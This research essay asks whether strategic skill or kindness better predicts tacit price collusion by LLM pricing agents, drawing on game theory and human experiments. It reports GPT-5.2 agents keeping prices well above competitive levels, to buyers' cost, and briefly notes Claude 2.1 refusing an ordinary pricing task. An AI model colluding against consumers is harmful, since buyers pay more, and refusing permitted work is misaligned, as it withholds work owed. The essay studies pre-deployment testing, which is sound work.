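# Strategic Capability and Prosocial Disposition as Predictors of Collusion Between AI Agents

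## The claim and the market in which it is tested

Algorithmic collusion occurs when rival firms' pricing software keeps prices above the level that competition would allow. Airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing software for decades. A firm can now leave its pricing entirely to an AI agent built on a large language model, a program that takes instructions and answers in ordinary text.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) put two copies of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, in charge of prices for two rival firms in a simulated market. Each agent had instructions to maximize its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation, and the agents could not message each other. The average price over the last 50 of 300 periods was 1.79, compared with about 1.47 under competition and about 1.92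 if a single owner controlled both firms.

Testing the model beforehand might have warned the customers of those two firms about collusion. A tester could have checked how kind the model is, by seeing whether it shares money or cooperates in simple games, and how well it plans ahead and predicts a rival. The hypothesis is that strategic skill predicts collusion better than kindness does.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

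Rivals collude when they keep prices above the competitive level at the expense of customers or other third parties. Collusion is explicit when they arrange it by communicating, for instance by agreeing on a minimum price. *AI and collusion* (2026), a briefing from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives an example from 2016 in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Collusion is tacit when rivals sustain it only by watching and responding to each other's market moves. If the two GPT-5.2 agents colluded, they did so tacitly.

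Competition law mostly covers explicit collusion. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) describes tacit coordination as a market outcome that competition law does not cover. The CMA notes, however, that it can sometimes remedy coordination through a market investigation, without showing that the firms had a common understanding. A regulator may therefore find no offence to prosecute afterwards, which makes a test before deployment more valuable.

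Economists disagree about what counts as collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, require both high prices and a reward-punishment scheme, in which a firm that cuts its price can expect its rival to respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without humans designing them to do so.

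The choice of definition matters because the strict one makes the skill hypothesis partly true by definition. It requires a reward-punishment scheme, and running one takes some understanding of strategy, or at least a long stretch of trial and error. The broad definition, however, also counts sellers who overcharge by mistake. It is safest to record prices and punishments as separate findings.

### The test market

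Calvano and colleagues built the market for their experiments with a simple learning program. Fish and colleagues used the same market to study language models, as did Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, and Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*. The market is convenient because researchers can compute its competitive price exactly, which they cannot do for a real market.

In each period every firm sets a price at the same moment, and customers then divide themselves among the sellers by a rule that economists call logit demand. With two firms, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

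w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w = exp((2 − price) / 0.25).

The 2 is the quality of the product, which is the same for both firms. The 0.25 is the degree of differentiation, or how different the two products seem to buyers. As it approaches zero, nearly everyone buys from the cheaper seller. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit is its price minus 1, times its share. The language models receive past prices and their own firm's sales and profits, but not this formula, so they have to work out the rest.

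The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of the market played once, the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone. A firm that raises its price earns more from each customer who stays but loses others, who buy from the rival or buy nothing. The gain and the loss balance when (price − 1) × (share of customers who do not buy from this firm) equals 0.25. At a price of 1.47, each firm has 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223, and the condition holds because (1.47 − 1) × 0.53 is about 0.25.

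A single owner of both firms loses money only when customers stop buying altogether, not when they switch between the firms, so the balance becomes (price − 1) × (share who buy nothing) = 0.25. This holds at the monopoly price, about 1.92, where 27 percent of customers buy nothing and each firm earns 0.337.

Cooperation between sellers therefore harms buyers. When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92, the two firms together gain about 0.23 per period. Buyers lose about 0.39 by the standard measure of consumer surplus for logit demand, because about a fifth of all customers stop buying and the rest pay more. In real markets, the CMA also lists less choice and weaker incentives to innovate among the harms.

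The benchmarks change with the number of firms, which is easy to miss when comparing studies. Lee and Park compute competitive and monopoly prices of about 1.37 and 2.00 for three firms, and Lee gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four. With more sellers, competition is stiffer and there is more to gain from colluding, but the temptation to cheat is also greater. In the four-firm market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three hold the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

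### The collusion index and its blind spot

To compare markets with different benchmarks, researchers place profit on a common scale. The collusion index, written Δ, is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit. Fish and colleagues multiply all quantities by 100, which makes the competitive profit 22.29 and the monopoly profit 33.75. Their GPT-5.2 agents earned 27.19 on average, so Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 / 11.46, or about 0.43.

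That number is lower than the average price would suggest. Had both agents charged exactly 1.79 in every period, Δ would have been 0.89. The gap arises because prices that vary between runs, between periods or between the two firms bring in less profit than a steady price with the same average. Δ therefore depends on both how high the prices are and how much they vary.

Below zero the index becomes ambiguous. Putting a few prices through the demand formula for two firms shows why.

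| Price both firms charge | Profit of each firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | −1.95 |
| 1.20 | 0.098 | −1.09 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.79 | 0.325 | 0.89 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 0.035 | −1.64 |

Profit rises with price up to the monopoly price, then falls. When two firms both charge 2.35, Δ is 0, the same as under full competition. Above that price Δ is negative, even though customers are worse off than under a monopolist. At 3.00, 96 percent of customers buy nothing.

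Lee and Park read a negative Δ as destructive competition below the competitive level. The price paths they print for some of their weaker models do run that low, so the reading is right for those runs. But Δ is computed from profits, and prices far above the monopoly level can also make it negative. Lee found both kinds of failure, including one model whose four-firm markets averaged a Δ of −0.15 at a mean price of 2.62, well above the monopoly price. Lee's remedy is to report a second index computed from prices, (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price), and to put runs with absurdly high prices in a separate category.

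The blind spot matters for the skill hypothesis. In Lee and Park's two-firm markets, Δ ranged from −2.20 to 0.98 across nine models, with five below zero. A model that improves from −2 to 0 has become better at running a business without learning to collude. A study comparing models of different general ability could therefore find a strong correlation between ability and Δ even if no model ever charged more than the competitive price.

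### Measuring skill

Strategic capability is skill at planning over many periods, predicting how rivals will respond, and recognizing what becomes profitable through repeated interaction. A model could be good at one of these and poor at another, so each needs its own test.

Testers can measure an agent's planning by removing its rival. Fish and colleagues gave single agents a market to themselves for 300 periods and checked whether they found the most profitable price. GPT-4 found it in all three of its runs and GPT-3.5 in none. The task requires an agent to explore, keep notes and act on them later, with no rival to be generous to. Disposition can still affect the results, however. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, objecting in one that such advice could "take advantage of consumers".

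Opponent modeling is the prediction of what a rival will do, especially in response to one's own move. The direct test is to have the agent forecast the rival's next price, with and without a price cut by the agent, and compare the forecasts with what the rival then does. A test based on play holds the rival's strategy fixed, computes the most profitable reply to it, and measures how much profit the agent forgoes. Calvano and colleagues made that calculation for their learning programs. The forgone profit is an imperfect measure of prediction because a program can learn a good reply by trial and error without representing its rival at all.

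To test whether an agent understands repeated-game incentives, one can change the incentives and see whether its prices change accordingly. The main variable to change is the discount factor δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that a player puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. An agent that puts no weight on future profit has no reason to fear retaliation, and agents that cannot remember past prices cannot retaliate, so in either case an agent that understands the incentives should price near 1.47. Calvano and colleagues varied both memory and δ, and the same design would work for language models.

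### Measuring kindness

Prosocial disposition is a tendency to give weight to another player's payoff, or to cooperate when it does not pay. Testers cannot observe it directly. They have measured cooperativeness, the score an agent gets in test games, and three games supply most of the scores:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, defecting pays each of them more whatever the other does, both do better if both cooperate, and the score is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates.
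- In the dictator game, the agent splits a sum of money with a recipient who has no say, and the score is the share it gives away.
- In a public goods game, each member of a group puts some of its money into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot by less than the number of members and splits it equally, and the score is the share of its money that the agent puts in.

The prisoner's dilemma is uncomfortably close to the collusion it might predict. Fish and colleagues point out that the repeated version amounts to a pricing duopoly with only two prices. The test market becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each firm may charge only 1.47 or 1.92. If both charge the high price, each earns 0.337, and if both charge the low price, each earns 0.223. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. Cooperating in this game means charging the high price at the expense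 of buyers, who are not players.

A selfish agent that expects to meet the same partner again has a reason to cooperate, so a high score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may reflect foresight as much as goodwill. The dictator game measures goodwill more cleanly because the recipient can never return the favor. A single cooperativeness score also cannot distinguish an agent that cares about its rival's profit, and so has a motive to keep prices up, from one that cares about customers and has a motive to bring them down. Lee and Park, citing earlier work, note that cooperation rates vary substantially with the model and the framing of the prompt.

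### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that strategic capability predicts collusion and disposition adds nothing. If a tester already knows how well an agent plans, models its rivals and understands repeated play, the agent's cooperativeness score should not improve the forecast of its prices. The weak form is only that capability predicts collusion better than disposition does. Disposition may still improve the forecast, but a tester who could run only one kind of test should test capability.

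The strong form of the claim is easier to refute. It fails if agents with the same measured skill collude to different degrees and their dispositions account for the difference. It also fails if prices change when an experimenter makes an agent care more about its rival or its customers without changing its skill.

Unexplained variation is not enough, however. Lee compared models from four providers, using each provider's cheapest tier with reasoning set to the minimum, and average Δ in the single-model markets ranged from −0.15 to 0.79. Lee describes this as a difference in "strategic disposition" at roughly constant capability. But price tier is only a rough proxy for strategic skill, and the dispositions are pricing habits, such as a model's opening price, rather than concern for others. The result counts against the view that capability explains everything, but the strong form does not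 claim that much.

Testing the weak form of the claim requires comparing how well the two measures predict collusion among the same agents in the same market. The weak form would be refuted if cooperativeness scores ranked the agents by collusion more accurately than skill scores did, or if skilled agents mostly priced near the competitive level while less skilled ones kept prices high. The two measures should be similarly reliable, since a skill test with hundreds of items will tend to outperform a dictator game played five times simply by being less noisy. The agents should also all be competent enough to find a profitable price on their own. Otherwise, some of the skill test's apparent success at predicting collusion will come from identifying the agents that cannot.

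## What theory says a colluding player must be able to do

The main argument for the skill hypothesis comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two selfish sellers who compete only once charge the competitive price of 1.47. If they compete repeatedly, each can make its next price depend on the other's last one, and the threat of retaliation can keep prices much higher.

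The general result is the folk theorem. If players repeat a game without end and care enough about the future, they can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each player more than the others could force it down to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that with two players this holds even if every threat must be credible, meaning that the player making it would want to carry it out.

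In the two-firm test market, a seller whose rival prices at cost can still earn about 0.07 per period, because some buyers prefer its product. If neither firm sells below cost, the theorem therefore allows patient sellers to settle at any shared profit between 0.07 and the monopoly profit of 0.337, including profits far below the competitive level of 0.223. The theorem shows that collusion can last, but gives no reason to expect it.

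### How retaliation holds up a price

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, described the simplest strategy for sustaining a high price, which game theorists call the grim trigger. Each firm charges the high price until any firm cuts its price, and then all of them charge the competitive price forever. The threat is credible because at the competitive price of 1.47, no firm gains by changing its price alone.

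Whether the threat works depends on three profits. Let C be a firm's profit per period while both collude, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its profit at the competitive price. With discount factor δ, colluding forever is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

Undercutting once and then facing the competitive price forever is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ).

Setting the first at least equal to the second and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives the condition for collusion to last:

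δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. In the test market, a firm whose rival charges the monopoly price of 1.92 does best by cutting to about 1.66. It then sells to 62 percent of customers and earns 0.4117, compared with 0.3375 if it had colluded and 0.2229 under competition. The critical discount factor is therefore

(0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888, or about 0.39.

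Most firms would easily meet that threshold. A firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year and resets its prices every week has a δ of about 0.999. Even with a δ of 0.95, the value that Calvano and colleagues used, colluding is worth 6.75, compared with 4.65 for undercutting.

An agent gains 0.074 once by cutting its price and loses 0.115 from a single period at the competitive price. If δ is above 0.65, one period of punishment followed by a return to 1.92 is therefore enough to deter a cut. An agent in this market only has to look one period past its own move, but it has to foresee that its rival will retaliate. Predicting retaliation may matter more here than planning far ahead.

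Cheating is harder to deter when there are more sellers. With four firms, the most profitable cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit from 0.201 to 0.355, and the critical discount factor rises to 0.56. One period of punishment now costs the seller 0.120, less than the 0.154 gained by cheating, so it doesn't deter cheating. Two periods are enough if δ is above 0.74.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for a market with a simpler demand formula. It proves that the threshold rises with the price the firms are trying to hold, and also rises when rivals are less likely to notice a price cut. In the test market, the threshold is only about 0.25 at a price of 1.79, the average that the two GPT-5.2 agents reached, compared with 0.39 at the monopoly price. If a rival has only an even chance of noticing a cut, the threshold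 for the monopoly price rises to 0.56, and at one chance in ten it is 0.87. A colluding seller therefore has to be able to watch its rivals as well as anticipate them.

The two-price version of the market, a prisoner's dilemma, understates the temptation to undercut. A player who cheats in that game can only drop to 1.47, which is below the most profitable undercutting price and gains just 0.030, so the threshold falls to 0.21. An agent could be patient enough to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and still undercut its rival when it can choose any price.

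The theory doesn't require colluding sellers to be kind. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 2010; first published in 1964) assumes that sellers wish to collude to maximize their joint profit, and examines why they succeed in some markets and fail in others. The theory also requires little understanding from the sellers. A program of a few lines can play the grim trigger without representing the future. The condition on δ determines whether a seller would lose by cutting its price, regardless of whether the seller found that out by reasoning, by trial and error, or from whoever wrote its code.

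### How kindness to a rival raises prices

A seller with no interest in the future can also charge a high price if it cares about its rival's profit. Suppose the market operates only once and each firm maximizes its own profit plus θ times its rival's, where θ runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (the rival's profit counts as much as its own).

Let c be unit cost, μ the degree of differentiation and q each firm's share of demand. Under logit demand, a small price rise by one firm has three effects. The firm earns more from the customers who stay, in proportion to q. It loses customers in proportion to q(1 − q)/μ, each worth p − c. And its rival picks up some of them, in proportion to q²/μ, which the firm values at θ(p − c) each. At the best price these effects cancel out:

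q − (p − c) q(1 − q)/μ + θ(p − c) q²/μ = 0.

Dividing by q and solving for the price gives

p = c + μ / (1 − (1 + θ)q).

With θ = 0, this is the competitive price, 1.47. The price rises to 1.58 at θ = 0.25 and 1.71 at θ = 0.5. With θ = 1, each firm prices as if it owned both, which gives the monopoly price. Two sellers would need a θ of about 0.66 to reach 1.79 this way. (The share q depends on the price, so one has to solve for the two together.)

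How a seller's kindness affects its price depends on whom it is kind to. Suppose the seller gives weight to buyers, measured by their consumer surplus, as well as to its rival. If both weights are 0.5, the price is about 1.44, slightly below the competitive level. If both are 1, the seller charges cost. Kindness leads a seller to overcharge its customers only if it favors its rival over them, and a cooperativeness score doesn't show which it favors.

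Kindness can also make retaliation-based collusion easier to sustain. When both sellers have a θ of 0.5, each minds the harm that undercutting does to the other, so cheating is less tempting. Punishment is also milder, because the price they fall back to is 1.71 instead of 1.47, but this effect is smaller. The critical discount factor for the monopoly price therefore drops from 0.39 to about 0.30. This is a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis because it gives disposition a role of its own, although most patient sellers in this market would exceed either threshold.

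### Telling the two kinds of seller apart

A strategic seller deterred by retaliation and a seller that is kind to its rival can charge the same price for years, but they respond differently when circumstances change. The table compares two selfish sellers who use the grim trigger at the monopoly price with two sellers who have a θ of 0.5 and treat every period as the only one.

| Situation | Price with the grim trigger | Price with θ = 0.5 |
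|---|---|---|
| Repeated market, no known end, δ above 0.39 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| Market played once, or a known last period | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| Rival has cut to 1.47 and stays there | 1.47 | 1.60 |

When a rival cuts its price, the kind seller lowers its own a little because that is its best response, but it doesn't punish the rival. Its pricing also doesn't depend on whether the market is about to close.

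Both tests are worth running, since either could mislead alone. A seller that retaliates out of something like resentment, without considering future profit, would respond to an undercut much as the strategist does. A known last period would distinguish the two, because the resentful seller would still keep its price high in that period if its rival had never cheated.

Ordinary market data are less helpful for identifying why firms collude. *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) represents collusion among real firms the same way, as a weight between 0 and 1 on partners' profits. Its test uses how a firm's prices vary with the features of its suspected partners' products, rather than how high those prices are. Applied to South Korean instant noodles, the test found no sign of the price collusion that the country's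 competition authority had suspected. Such a test can detect that firms price as if they shared profits, but it can't distinguish fear of retaliation from regard for the rival, because both enter the model as the same weight.

### Which of the stable outcomes gets played

If two sellers are both patient and understand retaliation, charging 1.92 is an equilibrium, and so is charging 1.47 forever. Each has to guess which price the other will choose, a problem economists call strategic uncertainty.

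The risk is easy to measure if we simplify the choice to two strategies, the grim trigger at 1.92 or always charging 1.47. A seller that tries the high price alone loses 0.105 in the first period and then gives up. Call this loss L. If the rival is also trying to collude, the seller gains the difference between collusive and competitive profit in every later period, minus what it could have made by cheating at once. Call this gain G. Trying is worthwhile if the seller believes the rival will go along with a probability of at least

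L / (L + G).

At δ = 0.95, G is about 2.15, and a 5 percent chance that the rival will collude is enough to make colluding worthwhile. At δ = 0.5, G is only 0.084, and the seller needs to be 56 percent sure that the rival will collude. Collusion is still sustainable at δ = 0.5, which is well above the threshold of 0.39, but a seller who thinks its rival is equally likely to collude or not should not collude.

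*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this number predicts what people do. In the main experiment, 252 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh each played 20 repeated games, matched at random with others in the session. Each game had a one-in-four chance of ending after every round, so δ was 0.75. Everyone earned $20 in a round if all cooperated and $11 if all defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned $20 plus either $9 or $1. Anyone who cooperated while somebody else defected earned $11 minus that same amount.

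The experimenters also varied the number of players. In a larger group, an attempt to cooperate succeeds only if everyone else cooperates. If a player needs a one-in-three chance of success and has three partners who decide independently, each partner has to be 69 percent likely to cooperate, because 0.69 cubed is about one third. The experimenters chose group sizes and payoffs that gave matching values of this required belief. The cooperation rates are from the last five games, when the players had experience.

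| Players | Extra pay for defecting | Required belief about each partner | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

The required belief predicts cooperation well in later rounds, which are closer to what a competition authority worries about. Pairs facing a $9 temptation and groups of four facing a $1 temptation ended up cooperating at similar rates, as the model predicts. It predicts less well in the first round, where people cooperated far more when it cost them little. Boczoń and colleagues found more unconditional cooperators in the $1 games and suggest that concern for others may explain part of the difference. Goodwill may therefore help start cooperation when the temptation to defect is small, even if it doesn't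 sustain cooperation in a group of ten.

In other sessions, the group size changed halfway through. When players went from groups of four to pairs, with $9 at stake, first-round cooperation rose from 18.3 to 60.0 percent in the next game. When others went from pairs to groups of four, it fell more slowly, reaching 16.7 percent by the end. Because the players' abilities and character stayed the same, neither a skill test nor a kindness test could have predicted the change without information about the game.

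Letting people talk removed most of the doubt. In the least cooperative setting, which had four players and a $9 temptation, free-form chat before each game raised cooperation to 98.8 percent in the first round and 80.6 percent in later rounds. But talk didn't work when the incentive to cooperate was weak. When the chance of another round was lowered to one half, cooperation was only barely an equilibrium, and even with chat it reached only 30.0 percent in the first round and 4.4 percent afterwards.

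I expect strategic skill to help only partly with this problem. It helps an agent read a rival's intentions and see that, at δ = 0.95, even a small chance of success justifies trying. But if two very capable agents each expect the other to charge 1.47, both will charge 1.47 and both predictions will be correct. Similarity may matter here as much as skill. The students' choices fitted a model in which players treat their partners' decisions as nearly independent. Copies of one language model have more reason to expect that they will all act alike, and if they do, adding more copies would not make the attempt as risky as it was for the students.

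### When skill works against collusion

Theory gives good reason to expect that skill will sometimes lower prices, because a seller with a good model of its rival can tell whether a price cut will bring retaliation. Against a seller that holds 1.92 whatever happens, the most profitable policy is to charge 1.66 in every period and earn 0.412 instead of 0.337. Against a seller with a θ of 0.5, a selfish seller settles at 1.54 while the other charges 1.63, and they earn 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. In both cases buyers still pay more than the competitive price, but less than if the skilled seller had colluded fully.

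Skilled players can also undermine collusion by relying on others to cooperate. Boczoń and colleagues ran a version of the $9 game in which only two of the four players had to cooperate for the group to succeed. These groups succeeded less often than pairs in which both players had to cooperate (25.5 percent of rounds, compared with 36.0 percent). Each player in the larger group had a reason to hope that two others would cooperate instead. In a market, the equivalent is a seller that undercuts its rivals while they keep the price up.

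The other part of the case is backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning. Suppose both firms know that a market will last exactly 300 periods. In period 300 there are no future profits to protect, so both charge 1.47. In period 299, each knows that the next price will be 1.47 whatever it does now, so it has no reason not to cut its price, and both charge 1.47 again. Because the test market has only one equilibrium when played once, the same argument applies to every earlier period, and the firms never collude. A less able player that reasons back only a few periods from the end would collude for most of the 300 periods and earn more.

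As Fudenberg and Maskin note, experiments and everyday experience both suggest that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation is that players aren't certain that their rivals are selfish and fully rational, and even a small doubt can have a large effect. Suppose a seller thinks its rival will probably charge 1.47 throughout but might be playing the grim trigger at 1.92. Trying the high price once costs 0.105 if the rival doesn't match it. If the rival does, nearly 300 periods of collusion bring in about 34 more than competing would. The attempt pays off if the chance that the rival is willing to collude is above about 0.3 percent. Even a selfish seller then has a reason to act as if it were willing to collude, so that its rival keeps thinking it might be.

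Most real markets have no announced closing date, so I think exploitation is the stronger of the two objections. Backward induction matters more for the tests. In a prisoner's dilemma with ten announced rounds, a selfish agent that reasons back from the last round to the first, and expects its partner to do the same, defects in every round and gets a cooperativeness score of zero. The same agent, setting prices in a market with no known end, may see that the threat of retaliation makes it worth keeping prices high.

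## Human experiments on intelligence, altruism and repeated play

Economists can measure how generous or intelligent people are in the laboratory and then watch them play a repeated game for money. Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they give some idea of whether fear of retaliation or regard for the other player matters more in people.

### Generosity and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

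Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, studied 278 people, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. In each round a player could either pay 2 units to give a partner b units or pay nothing. The value of b was 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session, and 30 units were worth a dollar. The game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round (a discount factor of 0.875). The computer also reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew when it reversed their own move but not their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner had meant to defect.

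Without these errors, the critical discount factor would be 2/b, or at most 0.67, and patient players could have sustained cooperation in every session. The errors make defecting in every round the only equilibrium when b is 3, but cooperative equilibria still exist at the three higher values. In the last four games of each session, people cooperated in the first round 54 percent of the time when b was 3 and 75 to 79 percent of the time at the higher values.

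Afterwards, most of the players played a dictator game, dividing $6 between themselves and a stranger from a later study. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Dreber and colleagues compared the givers with those who kept everything. In the table, a positive number means that givers cooperated more, and standard errors are in parentheses. The numbers come from Tobit regressions, which allow for people who always or never cooperate, so they are not exact differences in percentage points.

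| Behavior in the repeated game | No cooperative equilibrium (b = 3) | Cooperative equilibrium (b = 4, 5 or 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 0.160 (0.079) | 0.042 (0.051) |
| Cooperation in the first round | 0.549 (0.460) | −0.005 (0.418) |
| Cooperating after a partner's first defection | 0.125 (0.220) | 0.155 (0.226) |
| Returning to cooperation after punishing | 0.192 (0.092) | 0.100 (0.089) |

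Generous people cooperated more overall when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and were also readier to forgive. When it could be, giving had no significant relationship with any of the four measures. (One exception appears if the size of the gift replaces the yes-or-no measure: larger gifts then went with more forgiveness in the cooperative games.)

The capability hypothesis predicts this pattern. If retaliation makes defection unprofitable, selfish players who understand the game cooperate, and so do kind ones, so giving in the dictator game does not predict who cooperates. If retaliation is too weak, selfish players defect and only kind ones have a reason to cooperate. Most firms are patient enough for retaliation to work, so the right-hand column is the better guide to their behavior.

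The evidence for a difference between the two columns is weaker than it appears in the table. The coefficients for overall cooperation differ by about 0.12, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.09. Dreber and colleagues found a significant difference only after controlling for characteristics such as age and gender. The data for the cooperative games are also compatible with a coefficient as large as 0.14, so generosity may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

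The experiment did not measure strategic skill, but some players failed to cooperate when cooperating would have earned them more. When b was 8, 23 percent of players chose to defect in every round. That strategy earned an average of 21.0 units per game, while retaliating only after a partner had defected twice in a row earned 29.7. These defectors do not seem to have been especially selfish. In the games with cooperative equilibria, people who gave nothing in the dictator game were, if anything, less likely to defect throughout. Dreber and colleagues suggest that the defectors had not learned that cooperation earned more, which is hard to discover when a computer keeps reversing moves.

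The players' own accounts of their motives mostly support the same conclusion. Between 75 and 83 percent of players in the cooperative games rated earning the most points in the long run above helping their partner. But players who cared more about not upsetting their partner, or about doing the right thing, also cooperated more. Measuring altruism by how much money people give a stranger may miss goodwill that develops between partners, and two sellers who watch each other's prices for years are more like partners than strangers.

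### Groups sorted by intelligence and personality

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) came closer to testing the weak hypothesis, because it measured both ability and disposition in 792 participants at the University of Warwick. On the first day, participants took tests that included a Raven test, which measures reasoning with abstract patterns, and a personality questionnaire. Two days later they returned to play repeated games. Some sessions grouped people with similar levels of intelligence, agreeableness (which includes altruism, trust and a tendency to cooperate) or conscientiousness, while others mixed everyone together. Participants were not told how the groups were formed, and almost nobody guessed.

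In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75, and players changed partners when it ended.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring groups. The more intelligent players do not seem to have started out kinder. When asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, both groups gave similar answers.

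High scorers also played faster, so they had more practice by the end of a session, but practice does not account for the whole gap. After equal numbers of rounds, an estimated 21 percent of high scorers were using the strategy of always defecting, compared with 43 percent of low scorers. In both groups, a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, would have earned more than always defecting.

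Personality had smaller effects. Highly agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the other groups nearly caught up. Conscientious groups cooperated less, which Proto and colleagues attribute to their cautious members. They describe both effects as transitory, although the less conscientious groups cooperated over 15 percent more on average over whole sessions. Caution is neither strategic skill nor kindness, so this result does not fit neatly into a comparison of the two.

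The Raven test has right and wrong answers, while the agreeableness score depends on how people describe themselves, so some of intelligence's advantage as a predictor may come from better measurement.

### Refusing a short-run gain

Proto and colleagues also asked what the more intelligent players were doing differently. They compared the prisoner's dilemma with three other repeated games:

- In the stag hunt, two players who both choose stag earn 48 each, a player who chooses hare earns 25 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses stag alone earns nothing.
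- In the battle of the sexes, players earn nothing unless one claims the better role, worth 48, and the other accepts the worse one, worth 25, so the fair solution is to take turns.
- In a version with a compromise, two players who both hold back earn 48 each, a player who claims more alone earns 52 and leaves the other with 12, and both earn 10 if both claim more.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the compromise game, a player who abandons a successful arrangement gains immediately but loses later. In the other two games, the player loses both immediately and later. The next table shows how often players abandoned successful arrangements and how intelligence and agreeableness affected the chance that they would. Both traits run from 0 to 1, negative coefficients mean a lower chance of abandoning the arrangement, and standard errors are in parentheses.

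| Game | Immediate effect of a lapse | Lapses | Intelligence | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | gain of 2 | 2.5% | −5.28 (1.01) | −0.17 (0.84) |
| Compromise game | gain of 4 | 7.4% | −6.13 (1.74) | 1.04 (1.21) |
| Stag hunt | loss of 23 | 0.8% | −1.73 (3.25) | −7.03 (3.16) |
| Battle of the sexes | loss of 25 or 48 | 1.9% | −3.26 (1.84) | 0.55 (1.49) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an increase in intelligence score equal to a tenth of the range lowered the odds of a lapse by about 40 percent. Agreeableness made no detectable difference in that game. It was associated with fewer lapses only in the stag hunt, where lapses were rare and no player could gain from one.

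Cooperation rates fit the same explanation. The two intelligence groups cooperated at similar rates in the stag hunt and earned similar payoffs in the battle of the sexes, but differed widely in the two games with a temptation. The contrast is less clear in the lapse rates. Intelligence may also have reduced lapses in the battle of the sexes, and the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect was smaller there than in the prisoner's dilemma.

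Proto and colleagues compare the lapses to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Applying a known rule is a somewhat different skill from planning or predicting a rival's moves. A seller may understand that undercutting will start a price war and still cut its price on a slow day. If each of two grim-trigger players lapses in 2.5 percent of rounds, cooperation collapses after about 20 rounds on average. Such lapses matter little in a game that lasts four rounds on average, but they would end collusion early in a market of 300 periods unless the sellers forgave each other.

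The high scorers answered a partner's defection with defection at least as often as the low scorers did, so they were not simply more cooperative by nature. When the chance of another round fell to 0.5, cooperation stayed low in the low-scoring groups and in three of the four high-scoring ones. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, since the critical discount factor in this game is only 0.08, but it had become riskier. For a player choosing between the grim trigger and always defecting, cooperation was worthwhile only if the partner seemed at least 38 percent likely to cooperate, up from 16 percent when the chance of another round was 0.75. In the fourth high-scoring group, cooperation rose anyway. Proto and colleagues treat that session as an anomaly, but it could also mean that able players sometimes manage to cooperate even when conditions are unfavorable.

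Results also depended on who a player was grouped with. Cooperation in the low-scoring groups was about 14 percentage points lower than in the mixed sessions, and a person with a given score earned about 3 units less per round in a low-scoring group. The high-scoring groups did about as well as the mixed ones. In the mixed sessions, the higher-scoring players may have taught the others by punishing defection consistently. A tester may therefore learn little about a market from one seller's skill without also knowing who its rivals are.

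### Direct tests of planning and strategic skill

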